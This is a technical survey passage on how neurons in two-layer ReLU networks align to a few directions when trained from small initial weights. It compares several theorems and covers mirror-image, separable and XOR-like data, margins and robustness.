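The second theorem covers the growth of the prominent neurons until their size no longer depends on $\sigma$. It also assumes that no training input is nearly perpendicular to a prominent direction. That is, for some $\Delta>0$, $|\hat v^*\cdot x_i|\ge\xi+2\Delta$ for every prominent direction $\hat v^*$ and every input $x_i$. A small change in a neuron's direction then cannot switch any example on or off. This matters because the output is no longer negligible in this phase, and the growing neurons begin to disturb one another's directions.

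For data with $p$ prominent directions, Tsoy and Konstantinov compare the large network with one that has just $p$ neurons, one for each direction. A group of balanced neurons with a common direction and positive output weights acts as one balanced neuron with output weight $U=\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}$. The group and the single neuron remain equivalent during training. If the weights of a neuron in the group are $c$ times those of the single neuron, homogeneity makes their rates of change $c$ times as large too, so $c$ stays fixed.

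In the large network the members of a group are only approximately aligned, and the leftover neurons are small but present. The theorem bounds the effect of both. Choose any positive $\varepsilon$ no larger than $\Delta$ or 1/2. At a time $T_2$, for which the paper gives a formula, the following holds as $r\to0$:

- The weights of the prominent neurons have a size of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which does not shrink with $\sigma$.
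- Each prominent neuron is close to its scaled copy from the $p$-neuron network, with an error that tends to zero.
- The directions in the $p$-neuron network are still within $\varepsilon$ of the extrema where they started.
- Every other neuron $j$ has a norm of order at most $r^{\kappa_j}$.

The network may have learned little even after reaching a constant size. The bounds in the proof limit the output at $T_2$ to a small multiple of $G_{\max}\varepsilon$. If $G_{\max}$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.1, the output is at most a few hundredths, and the logistic loss is still close to its starting value of $\ln2\approx0.69$. The theorem therefore covers training only until about the point where the loss begins to fall. Describing later training requires an argument for the specific data.

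The guarantee is also pessimistic because its proof assumes the leftover neurons could grow at nearly the maximum rate in the second phase. The bound therefore relies only on the separation from the first phase. In practice, slow neurons keep falling behind, which helps explain why experiments show a clear effect at initialization scales far larger than the proof covers.

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) reports a similar sequence with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time. In a run with 1,000 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, the neurons first turned toward directions that depended on the labeling function and the sign of each output weight. The loss changed little at first and then fell rapidly. In networks of 4, 16 and 64 neurons with 20-dimensional inputs, the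 starting weights correctly predicted each neuron's share of the output once the network fit the data. This would be expected if the members of an aligned group grow in fixed proportions.

### Directions, neurons and ties

"Few" refers to the number of directions, but many neurons can be prominent. In the two-point example, 29% of all neurons align with the faster direction at any network width, and together they count as one effective neuron.

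In the strict limit, there is usually only one prominent direction. Two different extrema have the same $|G|$ only by coincidence or because the data are symmetric, and moving a single training point slightly would normally break the tie. XOR-like data have four prominent directions because their symmetries make the four growth rates equal. Without a tie, $p=1$ and all prominent neurons have output weights of the same sign. To leading order, the early network then predicts one class wherever these neurons are active and outputs zero everywhere else. Neither theorem guarantees that the prominent directions classify the training data well.

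At realistic initialization scales, directions that grow almost as fast as the fastest still contribute. If the fastest neurons have grown a thousandfold, a neuron in any direction with at least 80% of the maximum growth rate contributes at least a sixteenth as much as one of the fastest. The number of directions that matter in practice therefore depends on $\sigma$ as well as on the data. Some neurons may also not have aligned at all. In a four-point experiment in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), a network trained from small weights formed two dominant groups of directions, while some active neurons with small weights remained scattered.

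The extrema of $G$ don't depend on the number of neurons $m$, but wider networks may need a smaller $\sigma$ for the theorems to apply. The proof bounds the neurons' effect on one another by a multiple of $m\sigma^2$. With 10,000 neurons and $\sigma=0.01$, this product is already 1, and the bound no longer guarantees a phase in which the neurons evolve nearly independently. A wider network is also more likely to contain a neuron that starts near the border between two destinations and turns very slowly at first. The proof must allow time for the slowest prominent neuron to turn, which may require a still smaller $\sigma$.

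### How many directions there can be

$G$ is linear on each set of directions that activate the same examples, so each such set contains at most one extremal direction. This bounds the number of extremal directions by order $n^d$, the same as before, which is too weak to explain why experiments show only a few directions.

*Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) gives a partial explanation for large training sets. The sum that steers a neuron is an average over examples, and as $n$ grows it approaches its expected value for all directions at once, with a typical error of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. Once $n$ exceeds a multiple of $d\log d$, the extremal directions of the sample are therefore close to those of the underlying distribution. The sample's many activation patterns then no longer produce many clearly different directions.

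For a data distribution with symmetric inputs, Boursier and Flammarion find one direction when a single neuron generates the labels and two when a linear function does. They conjecture that the number is small whenever a small network generates the labels, but this is unproved.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, neurons can settle in a huge number of directions, on the order of $2^n$ if the $n$ inputs are mutually perpendicular. With such inputs, an update from one example does not change a neuron's response to any other. So if a ReLU neuron with a positive output weight starts inactive on a positive example, it stays inactive on that example throughout early alignment and turns toward the sum of the positive examples that did activate it. Each subset of positive examples gives a different direction.

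Such data are an exception to the rule that adding neurons does not add directions. If the inputs have equal lengths, a neuron that responds to $k$ positive examples grows at a rate proportional to $\sqrt k$. The fastest positive neurons respond to every positive example, but with 20 positive examples, only about one random neuron in a million does so at initialization. A network with a few thousand neurons will probably have none, so adding neurons can add new directions, including some in which neurons grow faster. The second theorem does not apply here because the sum of the positive examples is perpendicular to every negative example.

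### Two related theorems on early alignment

Boursier and Flammarion proved their alignment theorem for ordinary ReLU and leaky ReLU, with either the logistic or the square loss. They draw the data from a continuous distribution, which excludes exact coincidences, and start each weight at a size of order $\lambda/\sqrt m$. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/3, alignment takes until

$$\tau=\frac{\varepsilon\ln(1/\lambda)}{D_{\max}},$$

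where $D_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the averaged sum that steers a neuron. Up to that time, every output weight stays within a factor of $\lambda^{-2\varepsilon}$ of its starting value. With $\lambda=10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor is about 16. At time $\tau$, each neuron covered by the theorem is either inactive on all the data or close to a local extremum of $G$: a maximum if its output weight is positive and a minimum if it is negative.

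The threshold for $\lambda$ is explicit and independent of the width, but for general data it is unclear how the threshold depends on the number of examples and the dimension. The theorem also excludes neurons that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they should turn toward, because these can take arbitrarily long to start turning. A very wide network will have a small fraction of these neurons.

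Saddle points of $G$ cause a similar delay. At a saddle, $G$ has a maximum along some paths on the sphere and a minimum along others, and a neuron that passes close to one can turn arbitrarily slowly. Boursier and Flammarion's main theorem excludes saddles because no single time limit would then work for all neurons. A second version allows them under a stronger condition on the neurons. Tsoy and Konstantinov do not need to exclude saddles, because letting $\sigma$ go to zero for a fixed set of neurons gives each neuron enough time to turn.

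Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, relied on homogeneity alone. Their theorem covers any network whose output grows by a factor of $c^2$ when all its trainable weights grow by a factor of $c$, under mild regularity conditions. This includes deep ReLU networks in which only two layers are trainable, even if those layers are not adjacent. In place of $G$ they use the neural correlation function, which for the logistic and square losses is

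$$N(w)=\sum_i y_i\,H(x_i;w),$$

where $H(x;w)$ is the output of the network with weights $w$. From a small enough start, the weights stay small long enough for one of two things to happen. Either the whole weight vector nearly aligns with a critical point of $N$ on the unit sphere, or it shrinks much closer to zero. If the network is a sum of separate parts, such as neurons, the same holds for each part. For a single ReLU neuron, a critical point with positive $N$ must have $|u|=\|v\|$, and its direction is then a critical point of $G$. The destinations are therefore the same as before, although Kumar and Haupt do not assume a balanced start.

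An experiment illustrated the theorem using 20 neurons with squared ReLU activations and fixed output weights. The initial weights had a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, and the training set had 50 inputs on the unit circle. Over 50,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss barely changed, while every neuron's direction converged to a critical point of the correlation function.

For ordinary ReLU, their theorem requires that the simplified equations have only one solution from the starting point. They use the function $u_1|u_2|$ to show what can go wrong otherwise. Starting at $(1,0)$, gradient ascent can stay on the horizontal axis for any length of time and then leave toward the diagonal, so there is no time by which every solution has settled. In this example, only starting points on the positive horizontal axis cause this problem. Whether such points are equally rare for two-layer ReLU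 networks is an open question.

None of these theorems covers a network with three or more trainable ReLU layers. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, say that how to extend early alignment beyond two layers is wide open.

| | Tsoy and Konstantinov | Boursier and Flammarion | Kumar and Haupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers, smoothed ReLU | Two layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU | Two-homogeneous |
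| Starting weights | $\lvert u_j\rvert=\lVert v_j\rVert$ | $\lvert u_j\rvert\ge\lVert v_j\rVert$ | Must lead to a unique solution |
| Condition on the data | Odd dimension; in the second theorem, no input nearly perpendicular to a prominent direction | Continuous distribution; no saddle points of $G$ | No structural condition |
| Threshold for the initial scale | Exists, may depend on width | Explicit, independent of width | Exists, no explicit value |
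| Compares growth rates | Yes | No | No |

The result in the last row makes Tsoy and Konstantinov's more restrictive assumptions about the activation and the dimension worth accepting. Alignment alone leaves neurons at all the local extrema of $G$, and there may be many. Boursier and Flammarion's theorem bounds every neuron's growth equally, so it allows a neuron at a weak local extremum to be as large at time $\tau$ as one at the global extremum. Only the comparison of growth rates shows that the neurons at the global extremum later dominate the output, and that a network with $p$ neurons can replace the large one.

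## Linearly separable data: two directions and a straight boundary

Data are linearly separable if a flat boundary (a line in the plane, a hyperplane in higher dimensions) can separate all the positive examples from all the negative ones. The theorems for arbitrary data cover training only until about when the loss begins to fall, but for some separable datasets one can count the extremal directions exactly and analyze training through to its end.

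### Mirror-image data

Suppose that every example $(x,y)$ comes with a partner $(-x,-y)$, and that the activation is leaky ReLU with slope $\alpha$ on negative numbers. For any number $z$, $\phi(z)-\phi(-z)=(1+\alpha)z$, so the kinks cancel within each pair:

$$y\,\phi(v\cdot x)-y\,\phi(-v\cdot x)=(1+\alpha)\,y\,(v\cdot x).$$

Summing over the $n/2$ pairs gives

$$G(v)=\frac{1+\alpha}{2n}\sum_{\text{pairs}}y\,(v\cdot x)=\frac{1+\alpha}{4}\,v\cdot\mu,\qquad \mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

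A linear function on the unit sphere has exactly one maximum and one minimum, here in the directions of $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Because $|G|$ has the same value at both, there are two prominent directions, whatever the network's width. The calculation also holds for ordinary ReLU, where $\alpha=0$.

Because $G$ is linear, the early equations have an exact solution. Let $\rho=(1+\alpha)\|\mu\|/4$, and let $p$ be the component of $v$ along $\mu$. Then

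$$\frac{du}{dt}=\rho\,p,\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=\rho\,u,$$

and the rest of $v$ does not change. The sum $u+p$ grows like $e^{\rho t}$ while the difference $u-p$ shrinks. A neuron therefore ends up along $\mu$ if $u+p$ starts positive, and along $-\mu$ if it starts negative. A balanced neuron with a positive output weight that starts at a right angle to $\mu$ is within about 0.1° of it once $e^{\rho t}$ reaches 1,000.

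Let $A$ be the total squared norm of the neurons along $\mu$, $B$ the total for those along $-\mu$, and $z$ the component of the input $x$ along $\mu$. The network computes

$$f(x)=A\,\phi(z)-B\,\phi(-z)=\begin{cases}(A+\alpha B)\,z & \text{if } z\ge0,\\ (\alpha A+B)\,z & \text{if } z<0.\end{cases}$$

Both slopes are positive, so the decision boundary is the hyperplane $x\cdot\mu=0$ regardless of the sizes of the two groups. With $A=4$, $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the slope is 4.1 on one side and 1.4 on the other, but the output still changes sign at $x\cdot\mu=0$.

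### From the average direction to the largest margin

This early boundary can misclassify training examples even when another line would classify them all correctly. With nine positive examples at $(1,0)$, one at $(-0.3,0.4)$, and their ten negative mirror images, $\mu=(0.87,0.04)$. The example at $(-0.3,0.4)$ has a negative inner product with $\mu$, so the early boundary misclassifies it and its mirror image.

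The line perpendicular to $(0.29,0.96)$ classifies all 20 examples correctly and has the largest margin of any line through the origin. The margin of a flat boundary that makes no mistakes is its distance from the nearest training example, here about 0.29. We write $w^*$ for the unit vector perpendicular to the largest-margin boundary. The network has to turn its early boundary by about 70° to reach that one.

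Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, studied leaky ReLU networks without biases, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss. They proved that on any separable, symmetric dataset, apart from degenerate cases, a network with small enough initial weights converges to $w^*\cdot x$, up to a positive scale factor. The result holds for any width $m\ge2$ with probability at least $1-2^{-(m-1)}$ over the random initial weights. It can fail when all the neurons join the same group, which for 20 neurons happens about once in 500,000 draws.

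The proof divides training into three phases. While the weights are near zero, the neurons align with $\mu$ and $-\mu$ as above. The large network then stays close to an embedded copy of a two-neuron network, a construction that Tsoy and Konstantinov later generalized to $p$ neurons. Finally, the two-neuron network turns toward $w^*$ and $-w^*$. This last phase needs an extra argument because the comparison with two neurons is exact only as $\sigma\to0$ at a fixed time, whereas the theorem concerns unlimited training from a fixed small $\sigma$. Lyu and colleagues therefore also proved that a network with large weights stays near a largest-margin solution once it comes close enough to one.

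They had to follow the whole of training because general results about its end are too weak. For a network with weights $\theta$, the normalized margin is

$$\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_i\,y_i f(x_i)}{\|\theta\|^2},$$

where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of all the squared weights. Without the division, one could increase the margin just by scaling up the weights. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had shown that once the average loss falls below $(\ln 2)/n$, the direction of the weights converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum of $\gamma$. But a poor solution can satisfy these conditions too. Lyu and colleagues give a symmetric dataset on which a network with a smaller margin does so.

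On symmetric data, the network with the largest normalized margin is always linear. Suppose we replace each neuron $(u,v)$ with two neurons, $(u,v)/\sqrt2$ and $(-u,-v)/\sqrt2$. The total squared weight stays the same, and the output becomes $\tfrac12[f(x)-f(-x)]$, which is linear. The new margin on each training example is the average of the old margins on that example and its mirror image, so the smallest margin cannot decrease.

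### How much depends on the symmetry

Lyu and colleagues also showed how fragile the result is. Take any linearly separable dataset and a unit vector $w_\perp$ perpendicular to $w^*$, and add three positive examples:

$$Hw^*,\qquad \varepsilon w^*+Kw_\perp,\qquad \varepsilon w^*-Kw_\perp,$$

with $H$ and $K$ large and $\varepsilon$ small. Any flat boundary through the origin now has a margin of at most $\varepsilon$, and some network with a bent boundary has a larger normalized margin than any linear classifier. Training from small weights still leads to a flat boundary. With probability at least $1-2^{-m}$, the network converges to the single leaky ReLU neuron $\tfrac12\phi(w^*\cdot x)$.

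Growth rates help explain why. If $H$ is large enough, the distant example dominates $G$. Positive neurons that point along $w^*$ then grow at a rate roughly proportional to $H$, and negative neurons that point along $-w^*$ grow at a rate proportional to $\alpha H$. From a small enough start, the negative neurons become negligible and the positive ones act as a single neuron, which can only produce a flat boundary. The three points are extreme outliers, so the construction does not show that slight noise in ordinary data would have the same effect.

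The straight boundary also owes something to the missing biases. Leaky ReLU is the sum of a linear function and a multiple of the absolute value:

$$\phi(z)=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,z+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,|z|.$$

A two-layer network without biases therefore computes a linear function plus an even one, which takes the same value at $x$ and $-x$. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) conclude in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* that linear functions are the only odd functions such a network can express. They also prove that on symmetric data it learns in the same way as a linear network, but exactly half as fast with ReLU. The formula for $G$ has the same ratio, since $(1+\alpha)/4$ is 1/4 for ReLU and 1/2 for a linear activation. Appending a 1 to each input to allow biases would break the symmetry, because the input's mirror image would need a $-1$ there.

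When a linear rule is known to have produced the labels, Lyu and colleagues suggest creating the symmetry by adding the mirror image of every example. Zhang and colleagues warn that this can make the network fail on a task that is not linearly separable, even if it might otherwise have succeeded.

### Well-separated classes

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, had already found two directions on data without mirror images. They call a dataset orthogonally separable if examples with the same label have positive inner products and examples with different labels have zero or negative ones. This condition is much stricter than linear separability, since any single training example can serve as the linear separator.

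On such data, ReLU networks have exactly one positive and one negative extremal direction. Neurons near the positive one are active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and this pattern never changes again. The network therefore splits into two linear networks that train independently, one on each class. In the limit the output is proportional to

$$a\,\phi(w_+\cdot x)-b\,\phi(w_-\cdot x),\qquad a,b\ge0,$$

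where $w_+$ is the shortest vector with $w_+\cdot x_i\ge1$ for every positive example, and $w_-$ is its counterpart for the negative ones.

Two directions do not guarantee a straight boundary, even when the data are linearly separable. The two points at 120° in the previous section are orthogonally separable. Late in training, each group's output on its own point grows like $\ln t$, so its total squared norm is inversely proportional to the length of that point. The slower group belongs to the shorter point and therefore ends up 1.25 times as large as the faster one. The boundary, which had moved to nearly 90° from $x_1$, comes back to about 56°. The faster direction dominated only temporarily because the loss on $x_2$ stayed high until the slower neurons had grown. Neither group is active on the opposite side of the origin, so the boundary is not a single line.

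Phuong and Lampert tested their theorem with 100 neurons and 500 examples in 20 dimensions, using stochastic gradient descent. After training, the first-layer weight matrix effectively had rank two, and most neurons had a correlation above 0.9 with the predicted direction. For early alignment, however, they relied on the argument of Maennel and colleagues, which doesn't establish how long alignment takes or how small the initial weights must be.

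Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, assume that the cosine of the angle between $y_ix_i$ and $y_jx_j$ is at least some $\beta>0$ for every pair of examples. Consider a neuron with a positive output weight. Whenever an example $x_i$ lies on the hyperplane where the neuron switches on, the sum that turns the neuron has a positive inner product with $y_ix_i$. The neuron's set of active examples can therefore only gain positive examples and lose negative ones, so it changes at most $n$ times.

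While $k$ examples are active, the next change takes a time of order at most $1/(k\sqrt\beta)$. In the slowest case the neuron starts active on all the negative examples, loses them one by one, and then gains the positive ones. Adding up terms of the form $1/k$ gives a total alignment time of order

$$\frac{\log n}{\sqrt\beta}.$$

Min and colleagues sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so this time is $n$ times longer in the units used so far. By the end, every neuron is active either on exactly the examples of its own class or on no examples.

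The weights must stay small for that long, which requires a scale of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\log n}{\sqrt\beta}\right).$$

If the unstated constants are set to one, the explicit bound would require initial weights of about $10^{-400}$ for 100 examples and $\beta=0.25$, which is below the range of double-precision arithmetic. The bound is therefore far too strict to be a useful guide to the scale needed in practice.

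After alignment, the loss falls to zero at least as fast as a constant divided by $t$. The first layer also becomes nearly low-rank. Min and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank equals 1 when all neurons lie along one line, and they prove that it is at most 2 in the limit.

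Min and colleagues tested the predictions on handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST. Pixel values are never negative, so raw images cannot have negative inner products, but subtracting the average image made the data approximately well separated. The network had 50 neurons, with unbalanced initial weights of standard deviation $10^{-6}$. The neurons aligned with the sums of their classes within about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The stable rank dropped to almost 1 because the two class sums pointed in nearly opposite directions after centring. Alignment weakened somewhat as the loss fell, which they attribute to the imperfect separation. Still, the neurons aligned at an initial scale that ordinary software can represent.

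For more than two classes, *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that orthogonally separable data lead to neural collapse, in which the last-layer features settle into a simple structure with one pattern per class.

### Very wide networks and unused features

Separable data can also contain features that the straight boundary does not use. Morwani and colleagues analysed such data for infinitely wide ReLU networks with biases. In their data, the coordinates are independent given the label. A single cut on the first coordinate separates the classes with a margin of at least 1. No cut on any other coordinate does this, but at least one other coordinate separates the classes perfectly with a nonlinear boundary.

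If gradient flow converges, the final network has only two kinds of neuron, which point in opposite directions along the first coordinate and have equal biases. The output then depends only on that coordinate, regardless of how many others there are. This extreme simplicity bias has been proved for a family of distributions.

Morwani and colleagues reach this result by a different route from early alignment. They work in what they call the rich regime, where the neurons learn features from the data, with initial weights roughly equivalent in scale to Xavier's. They rely on a theorem by Chizat and Bach that the limit of training maximizes the normalized margin. They assume that training converges and do not follow how the neurons change along the way.

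To look for the same effect in real images, they trained a network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 output features of a frozen ResNet-50, a deep image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. They used the trained weights to pick a small set of directions in feature space, then built mixed inputs that took the components along those directions from one image and everything else from another. If only the chosen directions matter, the prediction should follow the first image.

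| Dataset | Directions kept | Predictions changed by swapping everything else | Predictions changed by swapping the kept directions | Accuracy | Accuracy of a new network without those directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 6.4% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12.0% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 36.0% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
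| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and the task in Waterbirds is to tell whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. Imagenette has ten equally common classes, so two random images have different labels 90% of the time, and the 89.9% therefore means that predictions almost always followed the ten chosen directions. The last column shows that the network could have used much more than the chosen directions. On Waterbirds, for example, a new network trained without the three directions was nearly as accurate as the original.

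These directions are combinations of features that a deep network had already learned, so the measurements are of little use for understanding how the ResNet itself uses pixels. The effect is also not specific to small initial weights. In the lazy regime, the weight matrix kept a high rank throughout training, but Morwani and colleagues found 15 directions on ten-class Imagenette that decided most predictions. Swapping everything outside those directions changed only 11.3% of predictions. On Waterbirds, where they used six directions, the same swap changed 20.7%. They found these directions by optimizing for the desired property, so the lazy results are weaker evidence than directions read off the weights.

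### The price of a straight boundary

A network can have a large normalized margin even when another boundary would be farther from the data. Suppose inputs have 401 coordinates. The first is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Each of the other 400 is randomly 1 or −1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. Except for a slight smearing of the values, this is the kind of data Morwani and colleagues' theorem covers, so a very wide network that converges will use only the first coordinate. Changing that coordinate by 1 is then enough to move an input to the boundary.

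A network could instead add up the absolute values of the other 400 coordinates and compare the total with 200. No shift shorter than 10 would then change a label. But this classifier needs two neurons for each coordinate and one for the threshold, and its normalized margin is only 0.10, compared with about 0.35 for the straight cut. Training favours the straight cut because it produces more output for the same total squared weight, even though it tolerates shifts only a tenth as large.

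The same problem occurs with data made of many clusters. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) considers clusters whose centres are nearly uncorrelated. Networks that reach a low loss on such data generalize well, but small, deliberate changes to the input easily make them misclassify it, even though a much more robust two-layer network exists. The result relies only on the first-order margin conditions, so it does not depend on small initial weights.

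*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) connects this weakness to neuron directions. With $K$ clusters grouped into two classes, ReLU neurons tend to learn only the average direction of each class, and a change to the input of order $1/\sqrt K$ can flip the prediction. A change this small is enough because each cluster centre has only a small component along its class's average direction. If a class has 100 perpendicular centres of length one, that component is 0.1. With a modified activation function, the neurons tend to learn the individual centres, and the network withstands changes of a size that does not shrink with $K$. The optimizer also matters, since Adam can learn a curved boundary on separable data, as a later section explains.

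Small initial weights do help against an attacker who moves an input off a low-dimensional subspace containing all the training inputs. Gradient descent never changes the part of a neuron's weights that is perpendicular to this subspace, so that part keeps its random starting value, which the attacker can exploit. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) cites a result by Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi that reducing the initialization scale makes networks more robust to such perpendicular changes.

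Morwani and colleagues tried to recover the unused features by combining the original network with a second one trained without the first one's preferred directions. Two independently trained networks made almost the same mistakes. On Waterbirds, the less accurate network correctly classified only 2.9% of the examples that the more accurate one got wrong. This figure rose to 14.5% when the second network was trained without the preferred directions. The combined pair was also much more robust to random noise in the ResNet features than a pair of independently trained networks.

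## XOR-like data: four directions

In the mirror-image datasets of the previous section, opposite inputs had opposite labels. When opposite inputs share a label instead, the vector $\mu$ is zero and the two-direction calculation no longer applies. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"), in which the label of each corner of a square depends on whether its two coordinates agree. Rotating the square by 45° and rescaling it puts the positive points at $e_1$ and $-e_1$ and the negative points at $e_2$ and $-e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the unit vectors along the first two coordinates. No straight line separates the classes, because the origin is the midpoint of both the positive pair and the negative pair and would have to be on both sides of the line.

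### Four extrema of equal size

For these four points, the alignment function is

$$G(v)=\frac18\big[\phi(v_1)+\phi(-v_1)-\phi(v_2)-\phi(-v_2)\big]=\frac{|v_1|-|v_2|}{8},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are now the first two coordinates of a single neuron's input weights. On the unit sphere, $G$ has its maximum of 1/8 at $\pm e_1$ and its minimum of −1/8 at $\pm e_2$. All four directions are therefore prominent. A neuron with a positive output weight turns toward $e_1$ or $-e_1$, whichever is on its side, and one with a negative output weight turns toward $e_2$ or $-e_2$.

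Without biases, four is also the smallest number of neurons that can classify these points. No ReLU neuron is active on two opposite points, so each point needs its own neuron, with an output weight that has the same sign as the point's label. With biases, two neurons are enough. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports six kinds of two-neuron solution across 296 trained networks. However, biases do not change the early directions. After appending a 1 to each of the four points, $|G|$ is still largest at $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$, with a bias of zero.

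The bare points have one technical drawback. The direction $e_1$ is perpendicular to both negative points, so a neuron pointing along it is exactly at the kink where those points switch on. If the neuron turns away from $e_1$ by a small angle $\theta$, $G$ falls to $(\cos\theta-|\sin\theta|)/8$, which has a sharp corner at $\theta=0$. The second theorem for arbitrary data excludes this case. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore analyse clusters of points that avoid the axes:

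- Every input lies within a distance $\delta$ of $\pm e_1$ or $\pm e_2$, and its cluster determines its label.
- The set of inputs stays the same if one swaps the first two coordinates, flips the sign of either, or flips the signs of all the other coordinates together.
- The first two coordinates of every input have absolute values of at least $\xi+2\Delta$, where $\xi$ is the smoothing radius of the activation and $\Delta>0$.

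The smallest example in the plane has eight points: positive ones at $(\pm a,\pm b)$ and negative ones at $(\pm b,\pm a)$, with $0<b<a$. For ordinary ReLU,

$$G(v)=\frac18\Big[\max(a|v_1|,\,b|v_2|)-\max(b|v_1|,\,a|v_2|)\Big].$$

Near $e_1$ this equals $(a-b)|v_1|/8$ and has a smooth peak. With $a=0.98$ and $b=0.05$, the smooth part extends about 3° to each side, and the growth rate at the peak is 0.116 instead of 0.125. $G$ decreases from $e_1$ to $e_2$, so there are no other extrema. Any planar dataset that meets the assumptions is a union of such groups of eight, so it has the same four extrema.

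In higher dimensions, Tsoy and Konstantinov prove the same result for tighter clusters, with $\delta+\xi<1/6$. At $e_1$, $G$ is at least $(1-3\delta-2\xi)/8$. In any direction with component $c\ge0$ along $e_1$, it is at most $(c+2\delta+2\xi)/8$. The maximum must therefore have $c\ge1-5\delta-4\xi$, which is close enough to $e_1$ that the neuron is active on the whole cluster at $e_1$ and on none of the cluster at $-e_1$. The symmetries then imply that the maximum is exactly at $e_1$.

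### The chance of finding all four

In the plane, each direction attracts a quarter of all random neurons, because half have the right output sign and half of those start on the right side. The chance that a given direction attracts none of $m$ neurons is $(3/4)^m$, so the chance of finding all four is at least

$$1-4\left(\tfrac34\right)^m.$$

The probability that the neurons cover all four directions is about 9% with four neurons, 62% with eight, 96% with 16, and 99.96% with 32. A network with four neurons can solve the problem, but it will usually miss a direction.

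Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, proved a similar result for the four corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$. Their network has $k$ neurons with output weight $+1$ and $k$ with output weight $-1$. Gradient descent trains only the input weights, using the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$. With $k=2$, training fails with probability at least 75%. The two positive neurons have an even chance of starting on the same side of the origin, which leaves one positive point with no neuron, and the same is true of the two negative neurons. With $k>16$, training reaches zero loss with probability above 99.7%, and every neuron ends up pointing close to one of the four points. The angle between them is at most about 14° for step sizes up to $0.01/k$ and correspondingly small starting weights.

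Since the output weights are fixed, the neurons in this network do not grow exponentially. Each useful update adds a multiple of the neuron's own point to its weights, and the accumulated sum soon becomes much larger than the starting weights. The neighbouring points of the other class push the neuron back and forth across the kink, but the component they add stays as small as a couple of steps. Clustering on XOR therefore does not depend on the feedback between the two layers, although the theorems for arbitrary data use that feedback to separate fast neurons from slow ones.

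Brutzkus and Globerson also studied a task where a convolutional network must detect whether a list of $\pm1$ pairs contains a pair with equal entries. Small networks could fit the training data while missing one of the patterns. Even among networks with no training errors, those with more channels had lower test error. The neurons of the larger networks still clustered around a few patterns, so extra neurons improved generalization by covering the patterns more reliably.

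The 25% share for each direction holds only for tight clusters. In the general case, Tsoy and Konstantinov prove attraction to $e_1$ for positive neurons whose starting direction has a component of at least $\delta+\xi$ along it. In high dimensions, most random directions have a smaller component. With 401 coordinates and $\delta+\xi=0.1$, only about 1% of random neurons meet the condition for a given direction, so a network needs about 400 neurons for a 96% chance that each of the four directions has at least one that does. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the proof does not determine what happens to neurons that don't meet the condition.

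### Following training to its end

Once all four directions have neurons, the second theorem for arbitrary data replaces the wide network with a network of four neurons. To go further, Tsoy and Konstantinov need to know where the small network ends up. They assume that its weights converge in direction to a symmetric solution, with one neuron on each of $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$ and all four equally large. Ignoring the tiny smoothing, this network computes a multiple of

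$$|x_1|-|x_2|,$$

so its decision boundary consists of the two diagonals of the plane.

Given this assumption, they prove that the wide network converges to a copy of the symmetric solution for every $\sigma$ below some threshold. Each group of neurons then acts as one of the solution's four neurons, and the share of the leftover neurons goes to zero. The proof resembles that of Lyu and colleagues for separable data, but it uses four neurons instead of two, and the symmetric solution, a strict local maximum of the normalized margin, replaces the largest-margin solution.

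| Statement | Status | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $\lvert G\rvert$ is largest at $\pm e_1$ and $\pm e_2$ | Proved | $\delta+\xi<1/6$ |
| The four-neuron network classifies every training example correctly at some time | Proved | $\delta+\xi\le0.01$; starting sizes within a factor of 1,000 of one another, the largest between 0.001 and 0.5 |
| The symmetric solution is a strict local maximum of the normalized margin | Proved | $\delta+\xi<1/6$ |
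| The four-neuron network converges to the symmetric solution | Simulated | Planar data, $\delta\le0.01$, neurons starting on the axes |
| The wide network converges to a copy of it | Proved if the previous row holds | $\sigma$ below a threshold with no explicit value |

The second and third rows do not imply the fourth, because a network can classify every example correctly and still converge to a different solution. When the four-neuron network reaches perfect accuracy, the proof gives $y_if(x_i)>4.67$ for every example, so the loss on each is below 0.0094. With up to 74 examples, this loss is below the $(\ln2)/n$ threshold of the general margin results, but those results do not establish which solution the network converges to.

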